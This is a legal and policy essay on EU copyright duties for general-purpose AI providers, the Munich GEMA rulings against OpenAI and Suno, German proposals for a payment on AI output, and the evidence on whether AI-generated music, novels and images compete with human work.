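Under Measure 1.4, signatories take proportionate technical steps to keep their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and they forbid infringing uses in their terms. Providers of open-source models cannot control how others use them, so they warn users against infringement in the documentation instead. The measure covers song lyrics that a chatbot reproduces from its training data, but not an original crime story, even if the story competes with novelists' work.

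Finally, measure 1.5 commits signatories to naming a contact point for rights holders and accepting precise, substantiated complaints about breaches of their commitments under the chapter. They must handle these complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. Jonas could use this route if his server log showed a signatory's crawler ignoring his robots.txt file.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in summer 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not make the copyright commitments.

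A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 53. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that neither signs nor follows a recognised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to have met its three chapters in another way. He founded a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen this supervision from the companies' side. If his account is right, the AI Office judges even non-signatories by the voluntary Code.

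A provider that signs the Code and follows every measure can still lose an infringement case, because the Code concerns the policy that the AI Act requires and does not change copyright law. Signing also doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act's other copyright duty, which is to publish a summary of the content used for training. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes three signatories that released new models without meaningful summaries.

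### Does the duty reach training outside Europe?

Many of the large developers do their copying in the United States or China. Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs only acts done in that country. This is why the Munich court applied US law to Suno's training in the United States. If Article 53 followed the same principle, it would not cover much of the copying that European authors object to.

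artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 106* states that every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own. Taken at face value, this requires a developer in California to respect Jonas's opt-out even if US law would let it copy his novels.

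Critics object that a recital is not binding. The Court of Justice has long held that recitals cannot justify a departure from the provisions that follow them. Article 53 itself requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in California. On this reading, a company that does all its copying there has no EU copyright rules to follow, and the recital would extend copyright in a way that the legislature never put into the binding text.

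The reply is that the Act regulates access to the European market, and that the EU often sets conditions on how foreign companies make what they sell there. A slaughterhouse in Brazil has to meet standards equivalent to the EU's to export meat to Europe, even though EU law doesn't govern Brazil. Courts also use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, and Article 53 is unclear on this point because it mentions European opt-outs without specifying where the crawler has to be. If it covered only copying in Europe, a provider could avoid most of the duty by moving its servers outside Europe.

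The reply is more convincing about the AI Act. It gives the Commission a plausible basis for fining a provider whose policy ignores European opt-outs when copying in California. It helps Jonas much less, because the copying in California would still not infringe his German copyright, so he could not sue over it under German law. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point. The question matters less in practice for companies that signed the Code's copyright chapter, because their commitment to follow robots.txt is not limited to crawlers in Europe.

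### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them in the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. This exception is already becoming less important because the leading providers have replaced most of those models.

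The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it considers the provider's commitments under the Code when setting the amount. It can also demand information, evaluate a model and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

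The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the copyright duties in Article 53. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and none are in that article. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the package's main changes. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) says that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is such a system because it runs on OpenAI's own models. The AI Office therefore supervises both the model and the chatbot, but authors gain no new rights.

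Mätzler dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission did not name the companies, but Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

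These requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine. No copyright fine or formal investigation had become public by early December. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" for the most advanced models and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The same officials also have to divide their attention between copyright and AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) leads with the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

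Rights holders have a minor role in enforcing these duties. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool to the public, but the European Commission describes it as a way to report providers of AI systems. The copyright duties fall on providers of models, and the separate channel for complaints about them is for companies that build products on those models. An author could still write to the AI Office, but the Act doesn't entitle her to an answer about her own book or a share of any fine.

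### What Germany would add

Recital 106 and the rule on companies outside the Code already partly meet Germany's demand for proof of compliance. Germany's proposal would require providers to prove that they comply with copyright law itself, whereas the Act now requires them to have a policy for complying with it. Putting the duty in a binding article would also largely settle the dispute over the recital.

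The natural place for such a duty is Article 53 of the AI Act. A provider might have to keep a record of every page its crawlers copied and any opt-out in force at the time. Someone would have to check those records, but recital 108 currently discourages the AI Office from examining individual works. If the legislature kept that restriction, a longer policy document could count as "proof". The legislature could instead let courts presume that a provider used a work unless the provider shows otherwise. That would change copyright enforcement, and Jonas could rely on the presumption himself. Cornelißen reports the demand for proof but not which of these options the government has in mind.

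Germany's call for easier opt-outs that rights holders can check involves both the AI Act and the Copyright Directive. A new rule on what counts as a valid opt-out would amend Article 4 of the Directive. The Commission could revise the training-summary template without legislation, and it is already working on a list of accepted opt-out formats. It is also finishing a study of an opt-out register that would recognise works by digital fingerprint. A right to be told by a provider, on request, whether it used a particular book would need new legislation. That right could go into either law, but authors could enforce it more easily under copyright law.

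The payment belongs in copyright law, because the AI Act has nothing comparable to build on. The Act's rules on output require providers to mark generated content so that software can detect it, and the Code adds safeguards against infringing copies. A chatbot's crime story satisfies both if it carries the mark and copies no one's wording. Its provider might still owe money under the German scheme, even after respecting every opt-out and publishing a complete training summary. Clara would then have a claim to a share, which the AI Act does not give her even when a provider breaks the rules.

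## Why would payment attach to outputs and not to training?

Hubig's case for an output payment is mainly about enforcement, and it has four steps:

1. An author who wants money for training has to prove that a developer used her work. She can usually do so only if the finished system reproduces it.
2. Developers often train their models outside the EU, and the law of the country where they copy the works decides whether the copying was lawful.
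3. When an AI service generates content for people in the EU, EU law can apply, wherever the developer trained the model.
4. A payment for generating content therefore needs neither proof of training nor a ruling on foreign law.

If this is right, a payment for outputs would be easier to enforce than a payment for training. But the claim that AI companies owe authors anything for output that copies nobody's work needs a separate justification.

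The best evidence on the enforcement problems comes from two cases that GEMA brought before the same chamber of the Munich Regional Court. GEMA largely won both, which counts against the argument that such claims are hard to win, but it won under conditions that most authors could not meet.

### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American, over nine German song lyrics. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), the Munich Regional Court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages on 11 November 2025. It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters.

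A language model consists of billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a line of text, so nobody can look up a song in it. GEMA's evidence therefore came from ChatGPT's output, which reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court compared the output with the originals and concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, because texts of that length and complexity do not match by chance. Thyagarajan reports on the legal news site Bar and Bench that the court considered that simple prompts do not shift liability to the user.

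The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model that the text-and-data-mining exception does not cover. The same chamber of Munich Regional Court I explained its reasoning on the exception at length in its later judgment against Suno (LG München I, 2026). The exception covers copying that prepares for an analysis, such as converting a file into another format, because the analysis extracts only information. It does not cover a song that remains in the finished model, since that copy does not prepare for any analysis.

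The text and data mining exception requires no payment because the legislature assumed that mining would hardly harm authors. In the court's view, that assumption no longer holds once the model contains the work itself.

### Six songs in Suno

The American company Suno offers a generator that turns a written prompt into a finished song. It trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, which it took from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloading. The recordings included the six songs in GEMA's lawsuit, among them "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". For "Mambo No. 5", only the chorus was at issue.

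GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a broad style such as "Latino Pop". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm. They made 338 attempts, from four for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for the German pop hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and submitted the most striking result for each song. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the similarities and that the lyrics largely dictated the tune. The judges played all the recordings in court and disagreed. They reasoned that the same words can be set to countless melodies, and that repeating a prompt does not steer the model towards any of them.

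The point about melody is convincing. The 176 attempts leave some doubt about how readily the generator reproduced that song, although GEMA said its other attempts had also produced infringing results. One recognisable result was enough for the court, because it was deciding whether the model contained the song, not how often a user would hear it.

LG München I describes two ways to prove memorisation. If the training data are known, a claimant can compare them with the output. Otherwise, researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to each next piece of its output, which is unusually high when the model reproduces memorised material. An outsider would usually need the company's help to do this. GEMA could use the first method because Suno did not dispute training on the six songs.

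Clara would struggle with either method. If a developer trained on all her novels but the model cannot reproduce a page of them, she has no output to compare, and she has no access to the training data. Her novels are also unlikely to be memorised, because researchers attribute memorisation mainly to works that appear many times in the training data. The web contains many copies and versions of "Daddy Cool", but probably not of a mid-list crime novel.

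Suno argued that its model could not store even 1% of its training data. The court found this irrelevant because GEMA had to prove memorisation of only six songs. But the figure matters a great deal to other authors, because if it is roughly right, most works used in training leave no copy in the model that their authors could detect. This is the best support for Hubig's point about proof, since memorisation gives a claim to authors whose works the model reproduces, and those are often the famous ones.

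The court also held Suno liable for the outputs. It prohibited Suno from reproducing recognisable reworkings of the songs and communicating them to the public. It also found that Suno communicated the memorised songs to the public by offering the generator in Germany, but it rejected GEMA's claim under the narrower right of "making available". The orders concern the six songs. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the judgment more broadly, as agreement that AI providers must pay creators appropriate remuneration. The orders would not cover a new disco song that copies no protected part of "Daddy Cool", but Germany wants providers to pay for that kind of output.

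### American law in a Munich courtroom

The court applied German law to the copies in the model, the offer of the generator and the outputs in Germany, but US law to the copying during training.

The court needed jurisdiction before it could consider the copying in the United States. It relied on a German rule that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court. The legislature introduced the rule in the 1960s with promoters in mind who travelled from town to town and held events with unlicensed music. The Munich judges applied it to the American copying. Only collecting societies can use this rule, so Jonas could not rely on it if he sued a developer himself.

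The judges then had to decide whether the training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. They spent 30 pages on the question, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno had argued that two American rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, showed training to be a highly transformative use. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that the Munich court nevertheless found no fair use. Under the ruling, as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) summarises it, a developer cannot rely on fair use if its music generator reproduces songs from its training data. So even GEMA's claim about training in America depended on the system's outputs, a connection that Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional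 Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026) also makes.

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls this the first European ruling that training conducted entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. More precisely, the German court found liability for that training under US law. Hubig correctly cited the case as one in which the court applied US law, but GEMA still won on that point. A European court can therefore find a provider liable for training abroad when the claimant can rely on a special jurisdiction rule and the provider's system audibly reproduces the claimant's songs.

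Even that success depends on how American law develops. If the US Supreme Court decided that such training is fair use, a German court applying US law could hardly ignore it, so European authors' rights over much of the training data would depend on that ruling. In London, the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI partly failed because the training took place abroad, as The Freelance notes. The London court also disagreed with the Munich judges about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

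Winning a case does not guarantee compliance either. LG München I notes that under international law a state can enforce its judgments only on its own territory or with the other state's consent. The court threatened Suno with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but if Suno copied the songs again in Massachusetts, GEMA would have to enforce that fine against whatever Suno assets or income German authorities can reach.

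Neither judgment is final. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), the OpenAI case was pending before the Munich appeal court in the summer and the Suno ruling could still be challenged. GEMA can already enforce the Suno orders provisionally if it provides security of €150,000 for each of the four main prohibitions.

Higher courts could weaken or strengthen rights holders' position. If they reject the idea that a model contains copies of memorised works, rights holders will lose their most successful claim so far. They could instead confirm the Suno judgment's boldest statement, that the exception does not cover any training on protected works if developers have no technical means of preventing memorisation. Developers would then need licences for much of their training in the EU. That would help authors considerably, but also give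 developers another reason to train outside the EU.

### Could the EU repair claims based on training?

In its February 2026 statement to the Bundestag, GEMA proposes remedies for both enforcement problems without requiring a payment on output. It wants the law to presume that a provider used the rights holders' works if the provider breaches its transparency duties. The provider would then have to prove that it did not. GEMA points to a similar bill in the French Senate and to support from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee.

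GEMA wants training abroad to be subject to the law of the place where people use the AI tool, not the place where the developer trained it. It warns that European providers would otherwise have to follow rules that their foreign competitors can avoid. It shares the doubt that authors could enforce recital 106 of the AI Act themselves.

Together, these changes would remove much of the practical case for moving payment to output, because Jonas could sue over a model trained in California without knowing what was in its training data. But a provider could still avoid the presumption by publishing the required summary, which need not name any individual book. Applying European copyright law to copying in California would also be a sharp break with territoriality, whereas regulating a service for people in Europe is routine.

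A larger difficulty is that the German output payment would go to Clara, who could not charge for training in the EU even if she proved that a developer had copied every page she has written. Problems of proof matter only to someone with a claim, and under EU law that is Jonas, because he opted out.

The government can reply that authors are free to withdraw their opt-outs and get paid. Jonas might prefer a modest payment that he can collect to a right that he cannot enforce. The offer is reasonable, but it also means that enforcement alone cannot justify the German scheme, since the scheme would pay many authors who currently have nothing to enforce. GEMA instead bases its demand for a share of output on competition, and how often generated content replaces human work is an empirical question.

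### Staats's right that authors could not use to refuse

The two most developed earlier proposals for an output payment came from talks given within a week of each other in November 2025. No public document shows that the government drew on either.

Staats (2025) presented his version, *KI Regelungsansätze*, on 10 November, the day before the OpenAI judgment. He would create a new exclusive right allowing authors whose works were used in training to permit or forbid the use of the resulting output, even if nobody could recognise their works in it. He would then immediately limit this right with a statutory permission for any output that differs enough from existing works. In return, authors would receive a right to payment, which only collecting societies could claim.

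Under current law, it is uncertain whether an output uses works that are no longer recognisable in it, as Staats explains in the written version from January 2026. The new right would settle that question. The permission would then take most of that right away, because obtaining a licence from each author behind each output would be impossible.

To avoid the problem of proof, Staats borrows from the levy on copying devices. A payment would be due if works of a certain kind, such as novels or photographs, are generally suitable for AI training. Nobody would have to show that a particular novel had contributed to a particular story.

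The written version adds that the statutory permission would apply only if the developer had a licence for the training. Staats thus wants AI companies to pay for both training and output. He does not regard this as paying twice, because the two are separate uses by different companies. The German proposal would instead reserve the output payment for authors who allow training for free.

Staats's condition partly brings back the problem he set out to avoid. If a developer trained without a licence, the permission would not apply and an author could forbid the output, but she would first have to show that her work was among those used. His model would therefore need the eased burden of proof that he proposes for rights holders.

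### Senftleben's basic payment

Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, spoke at a symposium in Munich on 14 November 2025. The judges in the Suno case later cited that symposium when they said that proposals for a new exception for AI training always include payment for authors.

Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, argues, like Hubig, that a provider can train its model anywhere, but the model's output is accessible in every country where the provider offers the system. He would require payment for literary and artistic output that would qualify for copyright if a human had made it. A generated crime story would probably meet this test, but a list of opening hours would not. Germany's test is whether the output competes with human works, which could lead to different results.

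Senftleben then asks how such a payment should fit with individual licences. A legislature could require both to maximise authors' income. It could instead permit all training and leave authors with only the collective payment, which would give developers nearly unlimited material but leave authors unable to refuse.

His compromise makes the collective payment the default for every member of a collecting society. An author could give up her share by notifying the society, either because she has a better offer from an AI company or because she objects to AI training on principle. If she withdrew without signing a licence, developers could no longer train on her works and she would receive nothing.

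Clara and Jonas would be in much the same positions under this model as under the German one. The main difference is that under Senftleben's model, an author who does nothing still gets her share if she belongs to a society, while the reports on the German submission leave this point open.

The basic payment would also help authors whose publishers negotiate for them. Senftleben warns that a publisher might call its contract with an AI company a "data supply agreement" and then dispute that authors are entitled to a share of the income. If the law guaranteed a basic payment to everyone else, an author could compare it with what her publisher passes on, and a deal that left her with less would be hard to defend.

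### Where does a chatbot write a story?

Hubig wants to tie payment to the place where AI generates content, but that place is not always obvious. Suppose a woman in Cologne asks a chatbot for a crime story, and a computer in a Virginia data centre produces the text. If generation means the computation, it took place in Virginia. The payment would then face the same territorial problem as a claim about training, and a provider could avoid paying by serving Europeans from servers abroad.

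The Suno case shows how much can depend on where a model is stored. Suno hosts its website in the United States, but it uses a contractor with servers around the world to reduce delays for users. It stored the model on servers in Germany for users there, which allowed the court to treat the songs memorised in the model as copies made in Germany. A provider that accepted a slightly slower service could keep its model out of the country.

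The natural solution is to base payment on where the user is, rather than where the computer is. EU law could require payment whenever a provider offers a service to people in the EU and delivers generated content to them there. Senftleben similarly refers to the countries where a provider offers the system, and GEMA refers to the place of use. Companies that sell digital subscriptions in Europe already have to identify their customers' countries to charge the right value added tax. For hosted services, then, the problem seems to be the wording. "Generate" is a poor choice for the legal text if the legislature means "supply to users in the EU".

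A charge based on where the user is would still miss some competing content. An advertising agency in New York could generate pictures there and sell them to a German supermarket chain. German illustrators would lose the work just as they would to an agency in Hamburg, but nobody in the EU would have used the generator. Staats would charge those who operate AI systems professionally in Germany or the EU, so his model would miss the New York agency too. To include it, the EU would have to charge for the use of generated pictures, and someone would have to trace where each picture came from.

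Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make payment for outputs hard to collect. If a design studio in Leipzig runs one on its own computer, the pictures are clearly generated in Germany, but the developer may not know the studio exists, cannot count its pictures and may earn nothing from them. A payment based on the provider's revenue or on the number of outputs would then bring in nothing.

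The EU could close this gap by charging the studio, as Staats's focus on professional operators would allow, or by adding a levy to powerful computers, much as Germany does for devices used for private copying. Charging studios would depend on businesses declaring what they do on their own machines, while a levy would also charge people who use their computers for video games or climate research. The gap may be tolerable while most people use hosted services, but it would grow if more of them ran capable models at home.

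For these models, a claim based on memorisation could even work better than a payment on output. LG München I held that a model can contain a copy of a song even if only an expert with full access to its parameters could make the song perceptible. By that reasoning, a studio that downloads a model containing "Forever Young" makes a copy of the song under German law as soon as the model is on its hard disk, before it generates anything. GEMA could not practically pursue every studio, but a company that hosts such downloads on servers in Germany might face a claim.

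### Payment for use without proof of use

Clara would not have to prove that a provider copied her books, so she could receive money from one that never did. A novelist whose first book appeared after the model was finished might also get a share. A provider that licensed every text in its training data could owe as much as one that took its texts from a pirate library. This makes it unclear whether the payment still compensates anyone for the use of their work.

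Staats's comparison with the device levy is a good first answer. That levy also raises the price of a phone for someone who never copies a song, and the law allows this imprecision because tracking private copying would be impractical and intrusive. Similarly, the large language models on the market were almost certainly trained on novels, even if nobody outside the companies that made them knows which novels.

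One weakness of this comparison, however, is that an AI developer can know what it trained on, whereas a phone manufacturer cannot know what its customers copy. Authors lack proof largely because developers do not disclose their training data, so the EU could require disclosure instead of giving up on proof. Disclosure would show which books a developer used, but not how much each contributed to a given story, because training blends the influence of millions of texts. Some flat-rate division of the money would still be necessary.

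Senftleben accepts that the payment would mostly apply to output that takes from human works only ideas, concepts and styles, which copyright does not protect. He offers three possible justifications for charging anyway.

One argument comes from an old proposal, *domaine public payant*, under which people pay to use material in the public domain. Nobody owns styles and ideas, but AI systems extract them from the whole repertoire of human works. Today's authors and performers maintain and develop that repertoire, so they could claim payment as a community. The claim does not depend on any particular person's work having been used, but it also gives Clara no personal entitlement. Staats objects that such proposals were meant for works whose copyright had expired, whereas AI companies train on protected works. He wants the money to go to the affected rights holders and not only to social and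 cultural funds.

Senftleben's next justification is closer to compensation for use. During training, a model derives parameters from human works, and every prompt activates those parameters again. The legislature could give authors a right to payment for this activation without a right to forbid it. An obvious objection is that human writers do something similar. A novelist who has read a hundred crime stories draws on them whenever she plots a new one, and she owes their authors nothing. A defender of the payment would have to argue that the machine's scale and speed make a difference, since what it learns from Clara's books can serve millions of customers at once.

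The last justification is based on harm. If AI output displaces human work, free training may harm authors too much to pass the three-step test, but a payment could reduce the harm to an acceptable level. Senftleben notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this approach in a 1999 case about a copy delivery service. On this view, authors receive money because the exception damages their market, so the strength of their claim depends on evidence of that damage.

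These justifications lead to different results for a developer that trains only on nineteenth-century novels and whose system might write crime stories that compete with Clara's. The developer would have to pay under the public-domain theory, because it draws on the human repertoire. If the right covered only the activation of what a model learned from protected works, the developer would owe nothing. The three-step test would not help Clara either, because a developer needs no exception to copy books whose copyright has expired.

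The German scheme, as dpa described it, would charge this developer if its stories compete with human works. Only the public-domain theory clearly supports that result, and it has the weakest connection to Clara's own books. If the government wants the payment to compensate for use, it could presume that a provider trained on protected works and let the provider, which has the records, prove otherwise. Clara would still not have to prove anything, and a developer that had avoided protected works would have a reason to open its records.

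## Which AI outputs compete with human works, and how strong is the evidence?

In tagesschau's wording of the German proposal, providers would pay when their models produce content that competes with works created by people. That could cover very little or nearly everything, because an output can compete in at least three ways:

- **It replaces a particular work.** Someone reads a chatbot's summary of an article and skips the article.
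- **It replaces works of the same kind.** A video maker generates background music instead of licensing a track. She had no particular track in mind, but some composer has lost a sale.
- **It helps to crowd a market.** People publish so many generated songs or novels that the average human work finds fewer buyers, although nobody can tell which output cost which author a sale.

The choice between these meanings matters a great deal for five ordinary outputs:

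| Output | Replaces a particular work? | Replaces works of the same kind? | Crowds the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop song | Rarely, unless it stands in for one recognisable hit | Yes, if people play or license it instead of another song | Yes, once someone uploads it, even if few people play it |
| News summary | Often, because it can stand in for the article | Yes | Yes, if chatbots take enough readers from news sites |
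| Advertising text | No, because a new campaign has no earlier text to replace | Yes, if the client would have hired a copywriter | Yes, if copywriters' fees fall |
| Private birthday poem | Hardly ever | Only if it replaces a bought card or a commissioned verse | No, because it never reaches a market |
| Software code | Rarely, unless it clones an existing program | Only if the user would have bought software or hired a programmer | Yes for a published app, no for an in-house script |

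If the law counted only outputs that replace a particular work, only news summaries, of the five kinds of output, would regularly trigger payment, and the scheme would do almost nothing for songwriters or novelists. Counting outputs that replace works of the same kind would add most pop songs and advertising texts, and some code. A test based on crowding the market would include even a song that hardly anyone plays.

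A provider often can't tell whether an output replaces something the customer would have paid for. A grandson and a greeting-card company can type the same request and get the same poem, but only the company would otherwise have paid a writer. A programmer who has an assistant write a test script would usually have written it herself, while a hairdresser who has an AI agent build a booking system might otherwise have bought software. A replacement test therefore depends on facts about customers, which someone would have to estimate from surveys for each kind of content.

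GEMA mixed two of the meanings when it asked the Bundestag for a payment on output. It wants payment when generated content competes directly with protected works and replaces them. It also wants to consider how much generated content enters the market and how far that reduces creators' income, which is closer to crowding.

Charging AI providers for replacing similar works also fits awkwardly with the purpose of copyright. *KI-Nutzung und Kreative* (Drexl, 2025) explains that copyright excludes competition by imitation and so promotes competition by substitution. For example, Jonas may not copy Clara's novel, so he has to win her readers with a different one. Germany's proposal would make AI providers pay for competition by substitution, which copyright encourages between human authors.

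Drexl, of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, thinks generative AI upsets this arrangement because it could push human works out of the market. The payment he outlines would not depend on whether an output competes with human works. Commercial providers and operators would give authors a share of their revenue for all AI use in the country. That avoids having to define competition, but it would also charge for the grandson's poem.

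### Music: many uploads, few listeners

GEMA told the Bundestag in February that 39% of the tracks uploaded to the streaming service Deezer were fully AI-generated. The share has risen since. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer press release from October, reports nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

The same press release puts fully AI-generated music at only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. If the share is still 85%, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Deezer pays no royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects. In July it also announced that it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer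 : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*.

Deezer's catalogue already contains many AI songs, but they replace very little listening there. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it gains when the industry worries about AI music. The low listening figure is more credible because it runs against that interest.

Deezer's count may still understate the competition. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and other services might not do the same. Streaming data also leave out much of the music that businesses pay for. A shop or an advertising agency that generates its own background music has no reason to upload it, so Deezer would not count it.

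Listeners may not notice when they are playing AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In an Ipsos survey for Deezer in eight countries, 74% of streaming users believed they had none. One track in a large collection is weak evidence that AI music is replacing human work, but it suggests that some people choose these songs or accept them when a service plays them.

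Some headline numbers are broader. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports the share of music released in July that "used AI". That could include a song that a singer wrote and recorded herself and then mastered with software, which is a human work that generated music might compete with.

The most quoted estimates of lost income are forecasts, not measurements of what composers have already lost. GEMA told the Bundestag that substitution by AI "will" cost music creators 24% to 27% of their income. That range draws on two studies. GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM commissioned the first, a January 2024 forecast, from the consultancy Goldmedia. The second came from PMP Strategy and CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies. According to Wendel, it put nearly 25% of creators' revenue "at risk" by 2028, as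 much as €4 billion. Both forecasts may prove right, but organisations that would administer the payment paid for or co-produced them.

### Novels on Amazon

The best market evidence concerns books like Clara's. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI detector, and matched the results to daily sales. None of the books came with a disclosure about whether they contained AI text.

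Books whose text was more than a quarter AI-generated made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue in their first three months. Most sold little, but some sold very well. The top one sold 80,431 copies and earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission. These books' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Their share of bestseller places rose especially steeply in crime and thrillers.

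The study's sample contains only books released since January 2023, so its cumulative catalogue starts from almost nothing. The catalogue grew 38-fold by early 2026, but it would have grown 13-fold even with the same number of releases every quarter. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. Older books tend to sell less, so revenue would probably have lagged behind the number of titles even without AI.

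A better comparison uses earnings over the same period after each book's release. Measured this way, books from 2025 earned less than books from 2023 in six of the eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, earnings fell in seven of the eight. The second result is more relevant to human authors, because AI books that sell poorly could lower the overall average without reducing what human authors earn.

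The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per human-written book rose 35%. AI text appeared in this genre last and had the smallest presence there. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that a general slump does not explain the losses elsewhere. But a fashion for fantasy could produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that their comparisons show only associations. The sales data also came from one of the "Big Five" publishers, which have an obvious interest in the question, although the researchers chose the books without looking at their content.

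I would not call this proof of lost sales, but it is much better than a forecast. — 

It rests on what people actually bought, in a market where an unknown crime writer would have to compete.

### Would readers choose the machine?

An earlier experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), tested whether AI text could replace expert writing. Three AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. No writer judged their own work.

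When the models were given only instructions and sample passages, the trained writers judged the AI text better written about a quarter of the time, while general readers slightly preferred it. The researchers then trained separate versions of one model on the complete works of 30 living authors. With these versions, the trained writers preferred the AI text for quality in an estimated 58% of comparisons, and general readers in 70%. For closeness to the author's style, the figures were 74% and 80%.

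The paper also gives these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For general readers judging quality, the ratio is 5.42. This is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human text, which equals the square of the ordinary odds. A 70 to 30 split gives odds of about 2.33 to 1, and 2.33 squared is about 5.4.

Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81. The writers in the experiment would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the cost of turning the raw text into a coherent novel, so the real difference is smaller, though probably still large.

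The experiment is stronger evidence of how well AI can write than of how well its books would sell. Readers judged short passages, not whole novels, and paid for none of them. The human writers were imitating somebody else, which is not how Clara writes. Nobody knew which passages were written by AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that many writers, after learning they had preferred AI text, began to see the value of writing in its process and intention. Book buyers who feel the same way might reject a novel if they knew AI had written it. However, the models in the experiment date from 2024, and current ones write better.

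Pangram, the AI-text detector used in the Amazon study, recognised 97% of the texts produced by ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. The Amazon researchers used a newer version, but they may still have counted some books containing AI text as free of it.

### Illustration and commissioned writing

The evidence is thinner for illustrators. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists, who reported fewer job opportunities, more stress, and pressure from clients and bosses to use AI. But most respondents strongly opposed generative AI, and artists who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey. Artists can also report that a client stopped hiring them, but they often don't know why.

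Data from online image marketplaces could provide firmer numbers, but a fall in human-made images after AI-generated images entered a marketplace could have more than one explanation. Illustrators might have given up because they sold less, or they might have started using AI themselves, in which case their new pictures would be counted as AI-generated.

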